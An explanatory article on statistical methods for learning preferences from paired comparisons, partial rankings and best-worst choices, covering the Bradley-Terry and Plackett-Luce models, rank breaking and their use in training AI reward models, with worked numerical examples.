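# Paired comparisons, partial rankings and best-worst choices as ways of learning what people prefer

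## What are the ways of asking people to compare things?

Comparative judgement measures preferences by asking people which of several things they prefer and inferring from their answers how much they value each one. Psychologists devised the first formal methods in the 1920s. Market researchers now use such methods to find out which product features matter to buyers, health economists to weigh treatments, and AI developers to train chatbots. People may choose between two things, rank a whole set, rank only the top few, or pick the best and the worst. These formats differ in how much effort they take and how much information they provide.

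The obvious alternative to asking for comparisons is a rating scale, on which people score each item by itself. In *Quantifying Staff Preferences for Workforce Retention Strategies*, Budhathoki, Humphreys and colleagues (2026) assessed six methods of asking health workers in remote Australia what would persuade them to stay in their jobs. They criticize ratings for not forcing trade-offs, since a respondent can give every item the same high score. They make the same criticism of rankings, which is harder to accept because nobody can put two items first.

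### Five formats, one respondent

Suppose an AI system has written five responses, A to E, to the same request. Each response is an item, and the items that appear together in one question form a choice set. A respondent, Ana, has read all five and would rank them from A, the best, to E, the worst. Her answers in each format would look like this.

| Format | Choice set | Ana's answer | What the answer leaves open |
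|---|---|---|---|
| Paired comparison | B and D | B | Where A, C and E stand |
| Single best choice | All five | A | The order of B, C, D and E |
| Full ranking | All five | A, B, C, D, E | Nothing about the order |
| Top-m ranking, with m = 2 | All five | A, then B | The order of C, D and E |
| Best-worst choice | All five | A best, E worst | The order of B, C and D |

In a full ranking, the respondent orders every item in the choice set, with no ties. In a top-m ranking, the respondent orders only the top m items. In a discrete choice experiment, economists usually ask for the single best choice, showing people competing products or treatments and asking which one they would take.

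The formats overlap when the choice set is small. A single best choice is a top-m ranking with m = 1, and a top four out of five is a full ranking, since only one response remains for last place. *Statistical Models of Top-k Partial Orders* (2024) therefore treats a top two out of three as the same event as the full order. A best-worst choice among three items also fixes the whole order. Among five, it leaves the middle three unordered, but a researcher can order them by removing A and E and asking Ana for the best and worst of the rest. Mühlbacher, Kaczynski and colleagues (2016), in *Experimental measurement of preferences in health and healthcare using best-worst scaling*, describe this repeated questioning as the way to get a complete ranking.

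In their basic form, none of these questions lets Ana say that two responses are equally good. Erdem and Campbell (2016), in *Preferences for public involvement in health service decisions*, suspect that people who cannot tell items apart then pick one at random. They tried a task that places three items at the corners of a triangle. The respondent clicks closer to the items she prefers, and a click in the exact centre means a three-way tie. In their British survey, the triangle and the best-worst question recovered similar preferences overall, so forcing a choice did not distort the general pattern there. The triangle also recorded how strongly people felt.

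### Incomplete and partial rankings

An answer can leave items unordered because the person never saw them or because she saw them but didn't rank them all. If the researcher shows Ana only A, C and D out of five items and she orders those three, she has given an incomplete ranking, and we learn nothing about where B and E belong. If she sees all five and names only her top two, A and then B, she has given a partial ranking. We then know that C, D and E all rank below B, but not how she would order them. A best-worst choice among five items is also a partial ranking, with A at the top, E at the bottom and three unordered items between them. An answer can be both incomplete and partial, as when Ana sees four of the five items and names only her top two.

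Authors use "partial" and "incomplete" in different ways. Sibony, Clémençon and Jakubowicz (2016), in *A Multiresolution Analysis Framework for the Statistical Analysis of Incomplete Rankings*, make the distinction described above. Turner, van Etten and colleagues (2018), in *Modelling rankings in R*, call both kinds "partial" and distinguish "subset rankings" from "top n rankings". The draft *A Post-Processing Approach to Fairness in Tie-Aware Rankings* (2026) reserves "partial" for rankings with ties and warns that other writers also use it for incomplete ones. *A comparative analysis of rank aggregation methods* (2025) calls a ranking incomplete if some pair of items has no stated relation, and counts a tie as a relation.

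The same ballots can be given different labels. In the Dublin North constituency in 2002, 43,942 voters ranked some or all of twelve candidates. The *Format Specification* of PrefLib, a public library of preference data, classifies these ballots as "incomplete", although every voter saw the full list of candidates. A second file holds the same ballots with the unranked candidates tied in last place, and there they count as "complete". Sibony and colleagues would call them partial. It is safest to check what the respondents saw rather than rely on the label.

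In *Learning Mixtures of Plackett-Luce Models from Structured Partial Orders*, Zhao and Xia (2019) imagine four friends choosing among four restaurants. One of them ranks three and "has no idea" about the fourth. She knows that the fourth restaurant is on the list, but her answer doesn't rank it above or below the others, so Zhao and Xia treat her answer as an order over three items only.

### The three kinds of best-worst scaling

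Best-worst scaling, the method built on best-worst choices, began as an experiment without a theory. Louviere, Flynn and Marley (2015) recall in *Introduction and overview of the book*, the opening chapter of their textbook, that Louviere drew up a small best-worst task at the University of Alberta in 1987 and gave it to a doctoral student. When she had completed it and asked how it worked, he said he had no idea but thought the extra choice might be useful. In the first published application, Finn and Louviere (1992) measured public concern about food safety and found little, which spared the authorities the cost of a campaign to reassure people. A formal theory followed in 2005.

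Asking about the worst item is useful because people rarely choose items near the bottom of their list as best. If Ana picks A whenever it is present, a researcher learns almost nothing about D and E from her best choices. The researcher could build new choice sets without the favourites, but it is easier to ask Ana a second question about a set she has already read.

What the respondent chooses among varies, and the method has three versions.

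In the object case, the items are whole things whose parts are not described, such as policies, brands, life values, or the five responses taken simply as texts. Ana names the best and worst responses.

In the profile case, the respondent looks at one thing and chooses among its features. Louviere and colleagues give the example of an airline ticket with six attributes: a fare of $650, six hours of travel, United Airlines, frequent-flyer points, no stops and no free drinks. The respondent marks the most and the least attractive of these. Each specific value, such as $650, is a level of its attribute, and a profile is one combination of levels. An equivalent question might ask Ana which she likes most and which she likes least among response A's length, tone and use of sources. We could not tell from her answer whether she prefers A to B, because the question is only about A.

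In the multi-profile case, the respondent again compares whole profiles, seeing three or more side by side and picking the best and the worst. This is a discrete choice experiment that also asks for the worst option. The five responses would fit this case if a researcher had deliberately varied their length, tone and sources to learn what each feature contributes. The number of possible profiles grows quickly with the number of attributes, and the six airline attributes already yield 512 different tickets.

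Budhathoki and colleagues chose the object case for their health workers because it can handle a long list of items and takes little effort from busy people, some of whom speak English as a second or third language. However, it cannot detect interactions, such as a housing benefit that matters only when the posting is long.

### Utility, error and the Bradley-Terry model

Erdem and Campbell say that a best-worst answer contains no information about how strong a preference is. This is true of a single answer, since Ana would say "A best, E worst" whether the gap between them was wide or narrow. Strength can be estimated only from many answers, with an assumption about why they vary. Rankings can be used in the same way, although Budhathoki and colleagues say that best-worst scaling measures strength and rankings do not.

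The psychologist Louis Thurstone provided the assumption in 1927, in what economists now call random utility theory. Each item has a utility, a number that stands for how strongly people prefer it. At the moment of choice, the respondent acts on that utility plus a random error:

perceived value of A = u(A) + error

A person picks whichever item seems better at that moment. Errors in her judgment will often reverse the order of A and B if A is only barely better, but will almost never reverse the order of A and E if A is far better. How often people choose A over B therefore measures the distance between the two items' utilities.

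Thurstone gave the errors a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve. A slightly skewed curve, the Gumbel distribution, leads to a simpler formula that the mathematician Ernst Zermelo had already found in the late 1920s while rating chess players. Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry rediscovered it independently in 1952, and it took their names. Hamilton, Tawn and Firth (2023), in *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model*, report that in practice the two versions usually give very similar results. In the Bradley-Terry model each item has a positive strength s, which is the exponential of its utility, and

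P(A over B) = s(A) / [s(A) + s(B)] = 1 / [1 + exp(−(u(A) − u(B)))]

If the strengths of A, B, C, D and E are 5, 4, 3, 2 and 1, Ana prefers A to B with probability 5/9 (56%) and A to E with probability 5/6 (83%). The second form of the equation shows that the predictions depend only on differences between utilities. Adding ten to all five utilities would change no prediction, so the model can rank five bad responses without any sign that they are bad.

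Five responses form ten pairs, and in principle each pair could have its own probability, but the Bradley-Terry model derives all ten from four free numbers. *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model* (Fang, Han and colleagues, 2026) points out that this rules out preferences that run in a circle, as in rock-paper-scissors, because no set of utilities could reproduce them.

### Rankings and the Plackett-Luce model

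The psychologist Duncan Luce extended paired comparison to larger choice sets in 1959. Under his choice axiom, the probability of choosing an item from a set is its strength divided by the total strength of all items in the set. Robin Plackett derived the corresponding model for rankings in 1975. The Plackett-Luce model treats a ranking as a series of best choices. To rank five items, for example, the respondent picks the best of the five, then the best of the remaining four, and so on.

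P(A, B, C, D, E) = 5/15 × 4/10 × 3/6 × 2/3 = 0.044

So Ana would give her "true" order only about 4% of the time. That is still more often than any of the other 119 possible orders, and 42 times as often as the exact reverse. With two items, the formula reduces to the Bradley-Terry model.

The probability of an answer depends on whether the ranking is incomplete or partial. Suppose a data file records only "A, B". If Ana saw only those two responses, the probability of her answer is 5/9, or 56%. If she saw all five and named her top two, it is 5/15 × 4/10, or 13%. Turner and colleagues found that most software for fitting the model accepts only one of the two kinds, so an analyst misled by the word "partial" could fit the wrong formula without noticing.

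Luce's axiom is a version of the independence of irrelevant alternatives, a much-debated assumption that the relative preference between two items does not depend on what else is on offer. In the example, A is 1.25 times as likely to be chosen as B when only those two are offered (5/9 against 4/9), and the ratio is the same when all five are offered (5/15 against 4/15).

This assumption is less plausible when two options are nearly identical. Suppose Ana is choosing between A and B, and we add a sixth response, F, which is A with two words changed and has the same strength of 5. The model predicts that B's share will fall from 44% to 4/14, or 29%. It is much more plausible that F would take its share almost entirely from A, leaving B's roughly unchanged. Economists call this the red bus–blue bus problem, after an example in which the model predicts that a commuter will become less likely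 to drive if the bus company paints half its buses another colour. Luce defended the assumption only for simple decisions. He expected that in complicated ones people would first sort the options into groups, and that the grouping would affect the result. Fang and colleagues say the assumption has survived because it is mathematically convenient.

### How AI training uses comparisons

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) applies these methods to AI systems. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) describes three steps. Developers first train a language model to follow instructions. They then collect people's preferences between responses and use them to train a reward model, which takes a request and a response and returns a single score. Finally, they adjust the language model so that its responses earn higher scores. The standard reward model is Bradley-Terry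 with scores in place of utilities, and its training penalty for each pair is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the person's choice. If the scores give A an 83% chance against E, the penalty is 0.18 when the person chose A and 1.79 when the person chose E. Because the score depends on the text, the reward model can also score responses that nobody has compared. Direct preference optimization (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023, uses the same pairs and the same formula but needs no separate reward model. Its score for a response reflects how much more probable the language model now makes that response than a frozen copy of the original model does, so training raises the probability of the preferred response relative to the rejected one.

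## How much does one answer reveal?

A reward model learns from pairs, but a single answer can supply several of them. If Ana ranks A, B, C, D and E in that order, she has placed A above B, A above C and so on, for ten pairs in all. Statisticians use the term "rank breaking" for splitting an answer into the pairs it implies. Counting those pairs is the simplest way to compare the formats, although it overstates how much long rankings reveal.

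### Counting pairs

A choice set of k items contains k(k − 1)/2 pairs, and a full ranking shows which item is preferred in every pair. A single best choice shows this for only k − 1 pairs, because we learn that the winner beats each of the others but not how the others compare. In a best-worst choice, the best item beats k − 1 others and the worst item loses to k − 1 others. Both counts include the pair of best and worst, so we subtract one and get 2k − 3.

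In an ordered top m, the first item beats k − 1 others, the second beats the k − 2 that remain, and so on down to the m-th, which beats k − m:

(k − 1) + (k − 2) + … + (k − m) = mk − m(m + 1)/2

| Answer | Pairs settled | k = 3 | k = 4 | k = 5 | k = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paired comparison (two of the k items) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Single best choice | k − 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 9 |
| Best-worst choice | 2k − 3 | 3 | 5 | 7 | 17 |
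| Ordered top two | 2k − 3 | 3 | 5 | 7 | 17 |
| Ordered top three | 3k − 6 | 3 | 6 | 9 | 24 |
| Full ranking | k(k − 1)/2 | 3 | 6 | 10 | 45 |

With three items, a best-worst choice settles all three pairs, just as a full ranking does. With four, it settles five of the six pairs and leaves open only the order of the middle two. Haider, Perschl and Rehbein (2025), in *Quantification of Biodiversity from Historical Survey Text with LLM-based Best-Worst Scaling*, chose sets of four for this reason. They had language models read 1,000 short reports by foresters and judge how abundant animals were in Bavaria in 1845. Their 2,000 best-worst questions gave 10,000 pairwise results, five times as many as 2,000 paired comparisons would have given. That is still only 2% of the 499,500 pairs that 1,000 reports can form.

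A best-worst choice settles a smaller share of pairs as the set grows, from 83% with four items to 38% with ten. Ranking the top two settles the same number of pairs, but leaves the bottom of the list unordered instead of the middle. This makes it more useful for choosing a winner, while a best-worst choice is better for someone who also wants to know what to avoid.

### Counting possible answers

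We can also measure how much an answer reveals by counting the answers Ana could have given. A question with N equally likely answers yields log₂ N bits, so a paired comparison yields one bit. With four items, she can name any of 4 as the best (2 bits), give any of 4 × 3 = 12 best-worst answers (3.58 bits) or give any of 24 full rankings (4.58 bits). The full ranking yields one bit more than the best-worst choice because it also gives the order of the middle two. With ten items, the three formats yield 3.3, 6.5 and 21.8 bits.

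These figures are upper limits, because a predictable answer carries less information. With the strengths of 5 to 1 used earlier, Ana prefers A to E five times in six, so that comparison yields only 0.65 bits. Bits also measure noise, so a respondent who answers at random produces the full number of bits but reveals nothing about what she values.

The two measures differ most for long rankings. A ranking of ten items settles 45 pairs but yields at most 21.8 bits, whereas 45 separate paired comparisons could yield 45 bits. With four items, six separate comparisons have 2⁶ = 64 possible outcomes. Only 24 of these fit a ranking, and the other 40 contain a circle, such as A over B, B over C and C over A. A ranking can't contain a circle, so once someone has put A above B and B above C, the pair A and C adds no information.

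### Why implied pairs are not separate answers

A single mistake can also make several implied pairs wrong. Suppose Ana skims the responses and mistakes E, the worst, for the best. Rank breaking then records four wrong pairs, with E over each of the others. Under the Plackett-Luce model, she puts E first with probability 1/15. If she had instead compared E with A, B, C and D on four separate occasions, with independent errors, E would have won all four with probability 1/6 × 1/5 × 1/4 × 1/3 = 1/360, so the four errors are 24 times as likely to occur together in the implied pairs.

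Hajek, Oh and Xu (2014), in *Minimax-optimal Inference from Partial Rankings*, point out that under Plackett-Luce, pairs with no item in common, such as A with B and C with D, are independent. An analyst could keep only such pairs, but would get at most five from a ranking of ten items and lose the information in the rest.

The true value lies between 5 and 45, and we can work it out from a lower bound that Hajek and colleagues prove on the error of any unbiased estimate. It implies that a ranking of k items carries information in proportion to

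k − (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/k)

We can measure how much a ranking reveals by treating it as a series of best choices, each from the items that remain, and crediting each choice from j items with 1 − 1/j. A paired comparison gets 1/2, so doubling an answer's total credit gives the equivalent number of separate paired comparisons. A single best choice gets only the first credit in the series. A best-worst choice gets the first two, if people pick the worst item by the same rule as the best, with the utilities reversed.

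| Items | Single best choice | Best-worst choice | Full ranking | Pairs a full ranking implies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.3 | 2.3 | 2.3 | 3 |
| 4 | 1.5 | 2.8 | 3.8 | 6 |
| 5 | 1.6 | 3.1 | 5.4 | 10 |
| 10 | 1.8 | 3.6 | 14.1 | 45 |

The values hold for randomly chosen sets of items with similar utilities, where a ranking of ten items is worth about 14 separate comparisons. An analyst who entered the 45 pairs it implies as 45 separate answers would report margins of error only slightly more than half as wide as they should be.

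The estimates themselves suffer much less. *Beyond Pairwise Feedback* (2026), a paper on training simulated robots, notes that rank breaking keeps the data but discards the joint structure of the ranking. For full rankings of randomly assigned sets, Hajek and colleagues prove that splitting into all the implied pairs comes within a logarithmic factor of the best possible accuracy. (Splitting other kinds of answers can bias the estimates.)

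### One winner from a larger set

The column for single best choices never reaches 2, however many items Ana sees. A theorem about search points the same way. Saha and Gopalan (2018), in *PAC Battling Bandits in the Plackett-Luce Model*, consider an algorithm that looks for the best of n items. In each round it shows k of them and learns which one wins, and it can use earlier answers to decide what to show next. It must finish, with probability at least 1 − δ, with an item that would beat the true best more than 1/2 − ε of the time. In the hardest cases, the number of questions it needs grows as

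(n/ε²) × ln(1/δ)

The set size k does not appear in the formula. With 100 items and ε = 0.05, the first factor is 40,000 whether the algorithm shows two items at a time or twenty.

The hardest cases are those in which one item is slightly better than the others, which are all equal. Each question has exactly one winner. If the algorithm shows pairs, each item appears in 2 out of every n questions and wins about half of them. If it shows sets of ten, each item appears in 10 out of every n questions and wins about a tenth of them. Either way, an item collects about one win in every n questions. The extra losses in larger sets are weak evidence against an item, since any item would usually lose to one of nine close rivals. Saha and Gopalan conclude that the difficulty of winning against more rivals cancels the benefit of testing more items at once.

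They also offer a less convincing explanation, based on bits of information. Choosing a winner from a set of twenty yields up to 4.3 bits, compared with 1 for a pair, but when the items are nearly equal, most of those bits come from chance.

An ordered top m cuts the requirement to n/(mε²) × ln(1/δ), so in the example a top five would bring 40,000 down to 8,000. It helps because each further choice is a new contest among the remaining items. *Combinatorial Bandits with Relative Feedback* (Saha and Gopalan, 2019) adds up the information from these successive choices and finds that the total is at most m times that of a single winner. Its algorithm never needs to show more than m + 1 items at once. Showing a longer list without asking for a longer answer brings no gain.

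"No improvement" describes how the requirement grows, so a modest saving is still possible. Nguyen (2022), in *Efficient and Accurate Top-K Recovery from Choice Data*, studied how many best choices are needed to identify a group of top items. Under the same choice model, the number scales as 1 + 1/k for sets of k items, so it levels off as the sets grow, whereas with full rankings it scales as 1/k and keeps falling.

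These results assume that everyone shares one set of utilities and that judging twenty items is as easy as judging two. They also assume the independence of irrelevant alternatives, because the algorithms combine evidence about A and B from sets that contain different other items. Near-duplicates such as A and F would violate that assumption. The finding that larger sets bring no gain applies to the hardest cases. *A Nearly Instance Optimal Algorithm for Top-k Ranking* (2017) finds that the advantage of larger sets depends on the difficulty of the problem. If one response is excellent and 99 are hopeless, a single question about ten of them can rule out nine.

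The results also depend on what counts as a correct ranking. In *Active Ranking with Subset-wise Preferences*, Saha and Gopalan (2018) set the harder task of ranking all n items and found the same pattern, with no gain from larger sets when each answer gives only a winner and an m-fold gain when it gives an ordered top m. But they don't count it as an error if an algorithm reverses two items whose strengths differ by less than ε, and unpopular items all have strengths close to zero. Suppose the best item has utility 0 and two poor ones have utilities −5 and −6. The poor items have strengths of 0.007 and 0.002, so with ε = 0.01 either order is accepted, although people would prefer the first to the second 73% of the time.

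Alovisetti, Mussi and Metelli (2026), in *Learning a Ranking from Human Feedback in Log-Concave Random Utility Models*, measure the error in utilities instead, so a reversal at the bottom counts as much as one at the top. Their results also cover a wider family of random errors, including the normal distribution. When every question shows the whole set, the number of full rankings needed in the hardest cases grows as V/ε², where V is an upper bound on the variance of the random errors. When the answers give only the winners, the number needed grows as V/(P × ε²), where P is the probability that the least popular item wins. E wins one question in fifteen, so learning the order of all five responses from best choices alone could take on the order of fifteen times as many answers. They leave formats between these two extremes as an open question.

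### Guarantees for longer rankings

These theorems mostly concern a fixed list of items, each with its own utility. A reward model constantly has to judge responses to new requests, so it must infer each response's utility from its features. For a long time, theory showed no benefit from longer rankings for that problem. *Preference-based Reinforcement Learning beyond Pairwise Comparisons* (Lee, Yi and Oh, 2025) compares three earlier upper limits on a method's error. The limit that Zhu and colleagues proved in 2023 grows with k², where k is the number of responses ranked, and two from 2024 grow with k³. Going from two responses to four therefore makes the first limit four times as large and the others eight times as large.

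This doesn't mean that longer rankings increased the error. An upper limit can be far above the real error, and in these proofs the gap grew with the length of the list, outweighing the benefit of the extra information. The limits also contained a factor of e^B, where B bounds the size of the reward model's parameters. If utilities can differ widely, some answers are so predictable that they reveal almost nothing, and the proofs in effect allowed for every answer being that predictable.

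Lee and colleagues propose M-AUPO, an algorithm that learns from rankings of up to k responses. For each request, it starts with the pair of responses whose relative utility is most uncertain. It then adds responses one at a time, as long as the average uncertainty of the set doesn't fall. The labeller ranks the set, and the algorithm updates its estimates.

The proof that longer lists help runs roughly as follows. The algorithm's final mistake on a request depends on its uncertainty about two responses, the truly best one and the one it currently favours. Because it picks sets for their average uncertainty, the set it shows is roughly at least as uncertain on average as that pair. A ranking of k responses removes uncertainty in proportion to k times the average. But there is only so much uncertainty to remove, depending on the number of features d, so the average has to shrink in proportion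 to 1/k. The error follows its square root. A sharper inequality about choice probabilities keeps the margin of error around the estimates from growing with k by more than a logarithm. After T rankings of k responses, the average shortfall in reward is then at most about

d / √(kT)

Doubling k has the same effect as doubling the number of rankings, so reaching a given accuracy takes about 1/k as many rankings. Lee and colleagues also prove that no method can get the shortfall below about d/(k√T), a factor of √k lower than their own method achieves. By Hajek and colleagues' count, the information in a ranking grows roughly in proportion to its length, which suggests that the saving is closer to k-fold than to the k²-fold this limit would allow.

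The guarantee has a second term, which shrinks faster as rankings accumulate but starts out very large and still has the e^B problem. This term is smaller by a factor of k⁴ if the algorithm splits each ranking into pairs than if it uses the Plackett-Luce formula directly. Even then, with five features, lists of five and B = 1, the main term becomes the larger of the two only after about 20 million rankings, ignoring constants and logarithms. The theorem explains why longer rankings should help with enough data, but it guarantees little for a dataset of ordinary size.

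The gains appeared much sooner in simulations. With five features and 100 possible responses to each request, the shortfall after 200 rounds fell steadily as the lists grew from two responses to ten. With the Plackett-Luce formula and lists of five, M-AUPO's shortfall was 0.04, compared with 0.08 for randomly chosen lists of five and 0.14 for a method that compared its current best response with one random response. Ranking longer lists therefore helped even when the lists were chosen at random. Splitting the rankings into pairs reduced M-AUPO's shortfall slightly further, to 0.02.

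Lee and colleagues repeated the test on 5,000 requests from each of two public datasets, and longer lists helped there too. An existing reward model generated the rankings in place of the human labellers. It could rank seven responses as reliably as two, which people may not be able to do.

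## How are answers turned into utilities?

An analyst can turn people's choices and rankings into utilities with simple arithmetic or by fitting a model of how people choose. The same answers imply stronger preferences under some models than under others.

### Counting best and worst choices

The simplest method for best-worst data is to give each item a score:

score = (times best − times worst) / times shown

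Scores run from −1, for an item that everyone always picks as worst, to 1, for one that everyone always picks as best. Haider and colleagues scored the foresters' reports this way, then rescaled the results to run from 0 to 1. *Best-Worst Scaling More Reliable than Rating Scales* (2017) applied the same formula to 3,207 words and phrases that people had judged for how positive they were. Each term appeared in eight different sets of four, and ten people judged each set, so every score summarizes 80 judgments.

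The equivalent for paired comparisons is to count wins. *A practical guide and software for analysing pairwise comparison experiments* (2017) warns that win counts usually put the items in the right order but don't show how far apart they are.

Analysts usually estimate the distances between utilities by maximum likelihood, which means finding the utilities that make the observed answers most probable. If 60 out of 100 people prefer A to B, the Bradley-Terry model fits best when P(A over B) is 0.6, which puts A's utility 0.41 above B's (the natural logarithm of 60/40). With more items, a computer adjusts all the utilities together.

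For best-worst data, *Accelerate Creation of Product Claims Using Generative AI* (2025) mentions two methods. One is the multinomial logit, which is Luce's choice rule written with utilities. The other is hierarchical Bayesian estimation, which gives each respondent her own utilities but pulls them towards the group average when she has answered few questions. Analysts often rescale the results to add up to 100, so strengths of 5, 3 and 1 would become 56, 33 and 11.

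### Exploding a ranking

Suppose Ana now compares only three responses, A, B and C, with strengths 5, 3 and 1, and ranks them in that order. Under the Plackett-Luce model, the probability of her ranking is

P(A, B, C) = 5/9 × 3/4 = 0.417

Economists call this model the rank-ordered logit. It is also called the "exploded" logit because the analyst splits each ranking into a series of best choices. Ana's ranking becomes two records, A chosen from all three items and B chosen from the remaining two, and a ranking of ten items becomes nine records. Ordinary software for single best choices can then estimate the utilities. For a top-m ranking, the splitting stops after m records.

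The rank-ordered logit can also include facts about the items and the respondents. Vanichbuncha (2017), in *Modelling Partial Ranking Data*, analysed a survey in which people ranked images of animals. Adding respondents' familiarity with each species and the starting position of its image improved the model's fit.

An analyst could also explode the ranking from the bottom. Ana would first pick the worst of the three, then the worse of the remaining two. If she picks the worst by the same rule as the best, with the utilities reversed, each item's chance is proportional to 1 divided by its strength. C's chance of coming last is then 1/(1/5 + 1/3 + 1), or 15/23, and

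P(C last, then B) = 15/23 × 5/8 = 0.408

The order is the same but the probability is slightly lower. Flynn, Louviere and colleagues (2008), in *Estimating preferences for a dermatology consultation using Best-Worst Scaling*, explain that the utilities for worst choices are the negatives of those for best choices only if the random errors are symmetrical, and Gumbel errors are not.

### Choosing the best and worst of a set

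If Ana says "A best, C worst" instead of ranking the three responses, the probability of her answer depends on how she arrives at it.

She may choose the best item first and then the worst of the remaining items. She picks A as the best with probability 5/9 and then C rather than B as the worst with probability 3/4, so the probability of making both choices is again 0.417. If she chooses the worst first, the probability is 0.408. With three items, these sequential models match the two ways of exploding a ranking.

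The third possibility is that she chooses both at once. This is the maxdiff model, short for "maximum difference", which comes from the formal theory of best-worst scaling that Marley and Louviere (2005), in *Some probabilistic models of best, worst, and best–worst choices*, developed. Ana picks the pair of items that seems furthest apart, and

P(best i, worst j) is proportional to exp(u(i) − u(j))

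The right-hand side equals i's strength divided by j's. For "A best, C worst" it is 5/1 = 5. The other five possible answers have values of 3, 1.67, 0.6, 0.33 and 0.2, so all six add up to 10.8 and the probability of "A best, C worst" is 5/10.8, or 0.463.

| Answer | Best first | Worst first | Maxdiff |
|---|---|---|---|
| A best, C worst | 0.417 | 0.408 | 0.463 |
| B best, C worst | 0.278 | 0.245 | 0.278 |
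| A best, B worst | 0.139 | 0.181 | 0.154 |
| B best, A worst | 0.056 | 0.098 | 0.056 |
| C best, B worst | 0.069 | 0.036 | 0.031 |
| C best, A worst | 0.042 | 0.033 | 0.019 |

Taken literally, maxdiff has Ana weigh 20 ordered pairs whenever she sees five items, which seems a lot to ask. A simpler procedure gives exactly the same probabilities. She picks a best and a worst independently, and starts again whenever she has picked the same item for both. With these strengths, she would have to start again 22% of the time.

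The formula is easy to get slightly wrong. *Experimental measurement of preferences in health care using best-worst scaling (BWS)* (Mühlbacher, Zweifel and colleagues, 2016) prints a version whose total includes the impossible answers in which one item is both best and worst. In the example, this lowers 0.463 to 0.362. The name is also confusing, because most software packages that offer a "MaxDiff" model use the best-first formula instead.

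These differences affect the estimates. Suppose people choose the best option first, options A, B and C have strengths of 5, 3 and 1, and an analyst fits the maxdiff model to their answers. With a very large sample, the estimated strengths would settle at about 3.4, 2.3 and 1. The order is right, but the preferences look weaker than they are. The analyst would predict that people prefer A to C 77% of the time, when the true figure is 83%.

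The data can show which model fits better, but not quickly. In this example, it would take about 250 answers for the evidence to favour the right model by twenty to one on average, even if everyone had the same utilities. (Whether people do choose in one of these ways is a question for experiments, and the formulas can't settle it.)

Mühlbacher and colleagues also object to maxdiff in principle, because it gives meaning to the size of the differences between utilities, whereas in economic theory utilities only need to put options in order. The sequential models also give meaning to these differences, since their probabilities depend on them. Anyone who rejects the assumption would have to give up all three models and report only the order of the options.

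### Which pairs give the right utilities

Rank breaking avoids these formulas, because the analyst only has to fit the Bradley-Terry model to the implied pairs. But it overstates precision, and some ways of breaking answers into pairs are also inconsistent, meaning that the error in the estimated utilities does not shrink towards zero as the analyst collects more answers.

In 2013, Azari Soufiani, Chen and colleagues showed in *Generalized Method-of-Moments for Rank Aggregation* which pairs an analyst can take from full rankings that follow the Plackett-Luce model and still get consistent estimates. The analyst can use all the pairs, every pair that includes one of the top k items, or every pair among the bottom k. The analyst can also compare the item in one position, such as third place, with everything below it.

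Using only neighbouring pairs from a ranking, such as first with second and second with third, gives inconsistent estimates unless all the items are equally strong. The shortcut is appealing because a ranking of ten items has only nine neighbouring pairs, and they imply the other 36. But among the three responses, A and C are neighbours only when B comes first or last, so the analyst never compares them in the rankings A, B, C and C, B, A, although A, B, C is ten times as common. In the remaining rankings, A is above C only 3.3 times as often as C is above A, when the true ratio is 5.

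The guarantee for the safe breakings depends on the model being right. In simulations with ten items, breaking rankings into all their pairs was about as accurate as fitting the Plackett-Luce formula directly. On 5,000 real rankings of ten kinds of sushi it did worse, which Azari Soufiani and colleagues attribute to the model's poor fit to those data. However, the comparison somewhat favored direct fitting, because they treated the estimates it gave from all 5,000 rankings as the truth.

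*Data-driven Rank Breaking for Efficient Rank Aggregation* (Khetan and Oh, 2016) explains that giving equal weight to every pair a partial ranking settles generally produces inconsistent estimates. The paper's remedy begins with separators. An item is a separator if the ranking places every other item either above or below it, with at least one below. The analyst compares each separator with the items below it and discards all other pairs.

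If Ana picks A as the best of five responses and E as the worst, A is a separator because the other four rank below it. B, C and D are not separators because their order is unknown, and neither is E, because nothing ranks below it. Her answer settles seven pairs, but the analyst may use only the four that include A, because the three that put B, C and D above E would bias the estimates.

For example, suppose people rank just three items, A, B and C, by the Plackett-Luce model, again with strengths of 5, 3 and 1, but report only which one comes last. C comes last 69% of the time, B 21% and A 10%. An analyst who breaks these answers into pairs will find that A beats C 7.1 times as often as C beats A. The fitted strengths will be 7.1, 3.3 and 1, so A looks much stronger than it is.

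However, this result assumes that people find the worst item by ranking everything from the top and seeing what is left. If they instead pick it directly, by applying the choice rule to reversed utilities, they choose C as worst 15 times in 23 and A 3 times in 23. The ratio is then exactly 5, and breaking the answers into pairs gives the right strengths. The same holds for best-worst answers if people choose the best item first and then apply the reversed rule to the rest, so all seven of Ana's pairs would be safe to use. An analyst therefore needs a view about how people choose the worst item to tell whether those last three pairs are useful or harmful.

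The pairs also need the right weights. Khetan and Oh divide a total weight of 1 equally among each separator's comparisons. In a full ranking of five items, the winner's four pairs get 1/4 each, the runner-up's three pairs get 1/3 each, and so on, so every choice in the series counts equally. In simulations with top-m rankings of 128 items from a list of 1,024, this method was as accurate as the full Plackett-Luce formula, while weighting all pairs equally was less accurate.

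Consistency guarantees accuracy only in large samples, and a slightly biased method can be more accurate in small ones if its estimates vary less. In Khetan and Oh's simulations, an inconsistent breaking had the smaller error when there were few answers. Vanichbuncha compared several weightings and found that the best choice changed when only a few people had ranked the items.

Little of this carries over to other kinds of random error. *Computational and Statistical Tradeoffs in Learning to Rank* (2016) reports that for random utility models in general, no way of breaking answers into pairs is consistent. With full rankings, however, Alovisetti and colleagues count how often each item ranks above each other item. This gives an unbiased estimate of how often people prefer it, whatever the shape of the errors, and is enough to recover the order of the utilities. The analyst must still assume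 a shape for the errors to estimate how far apart the utilities are.

### Adding up the compatible rankings

If the Plackett-Luce model is right, there is an exact way to handle a partial ranking. The analyst lists every full ranking that fits the answer and adds up their probabilities. Yamashita, Taniguchi and colleagues (2026), in *Policy Optimization with Multiple Verifiers via Pareto Rankings*, give a simple example. Suppose three items are equally strong, and we know only that A beats both of the others. Two rankings fit:

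P(A, B, C) + P(A, C, B) = 1/6 + 1/6 = 1/3

Rank breaking would treat the answer as two separate wins, each with probability 1/2, and multiply them to get 1/4. This is too low because both wins depend on the same random error in how Ana sees A. Given that A has beaten B, its chance of beating C rises from 1/2 to 2/3, so the true probability is 1/2 × 2/3 = 1/3. Multiplying can also give too high a figure. For equal items ranked in the order A, B, C, multiplying the probabilities for the two neighbouring pairs gives 1/4, but the true probability is 1/6.

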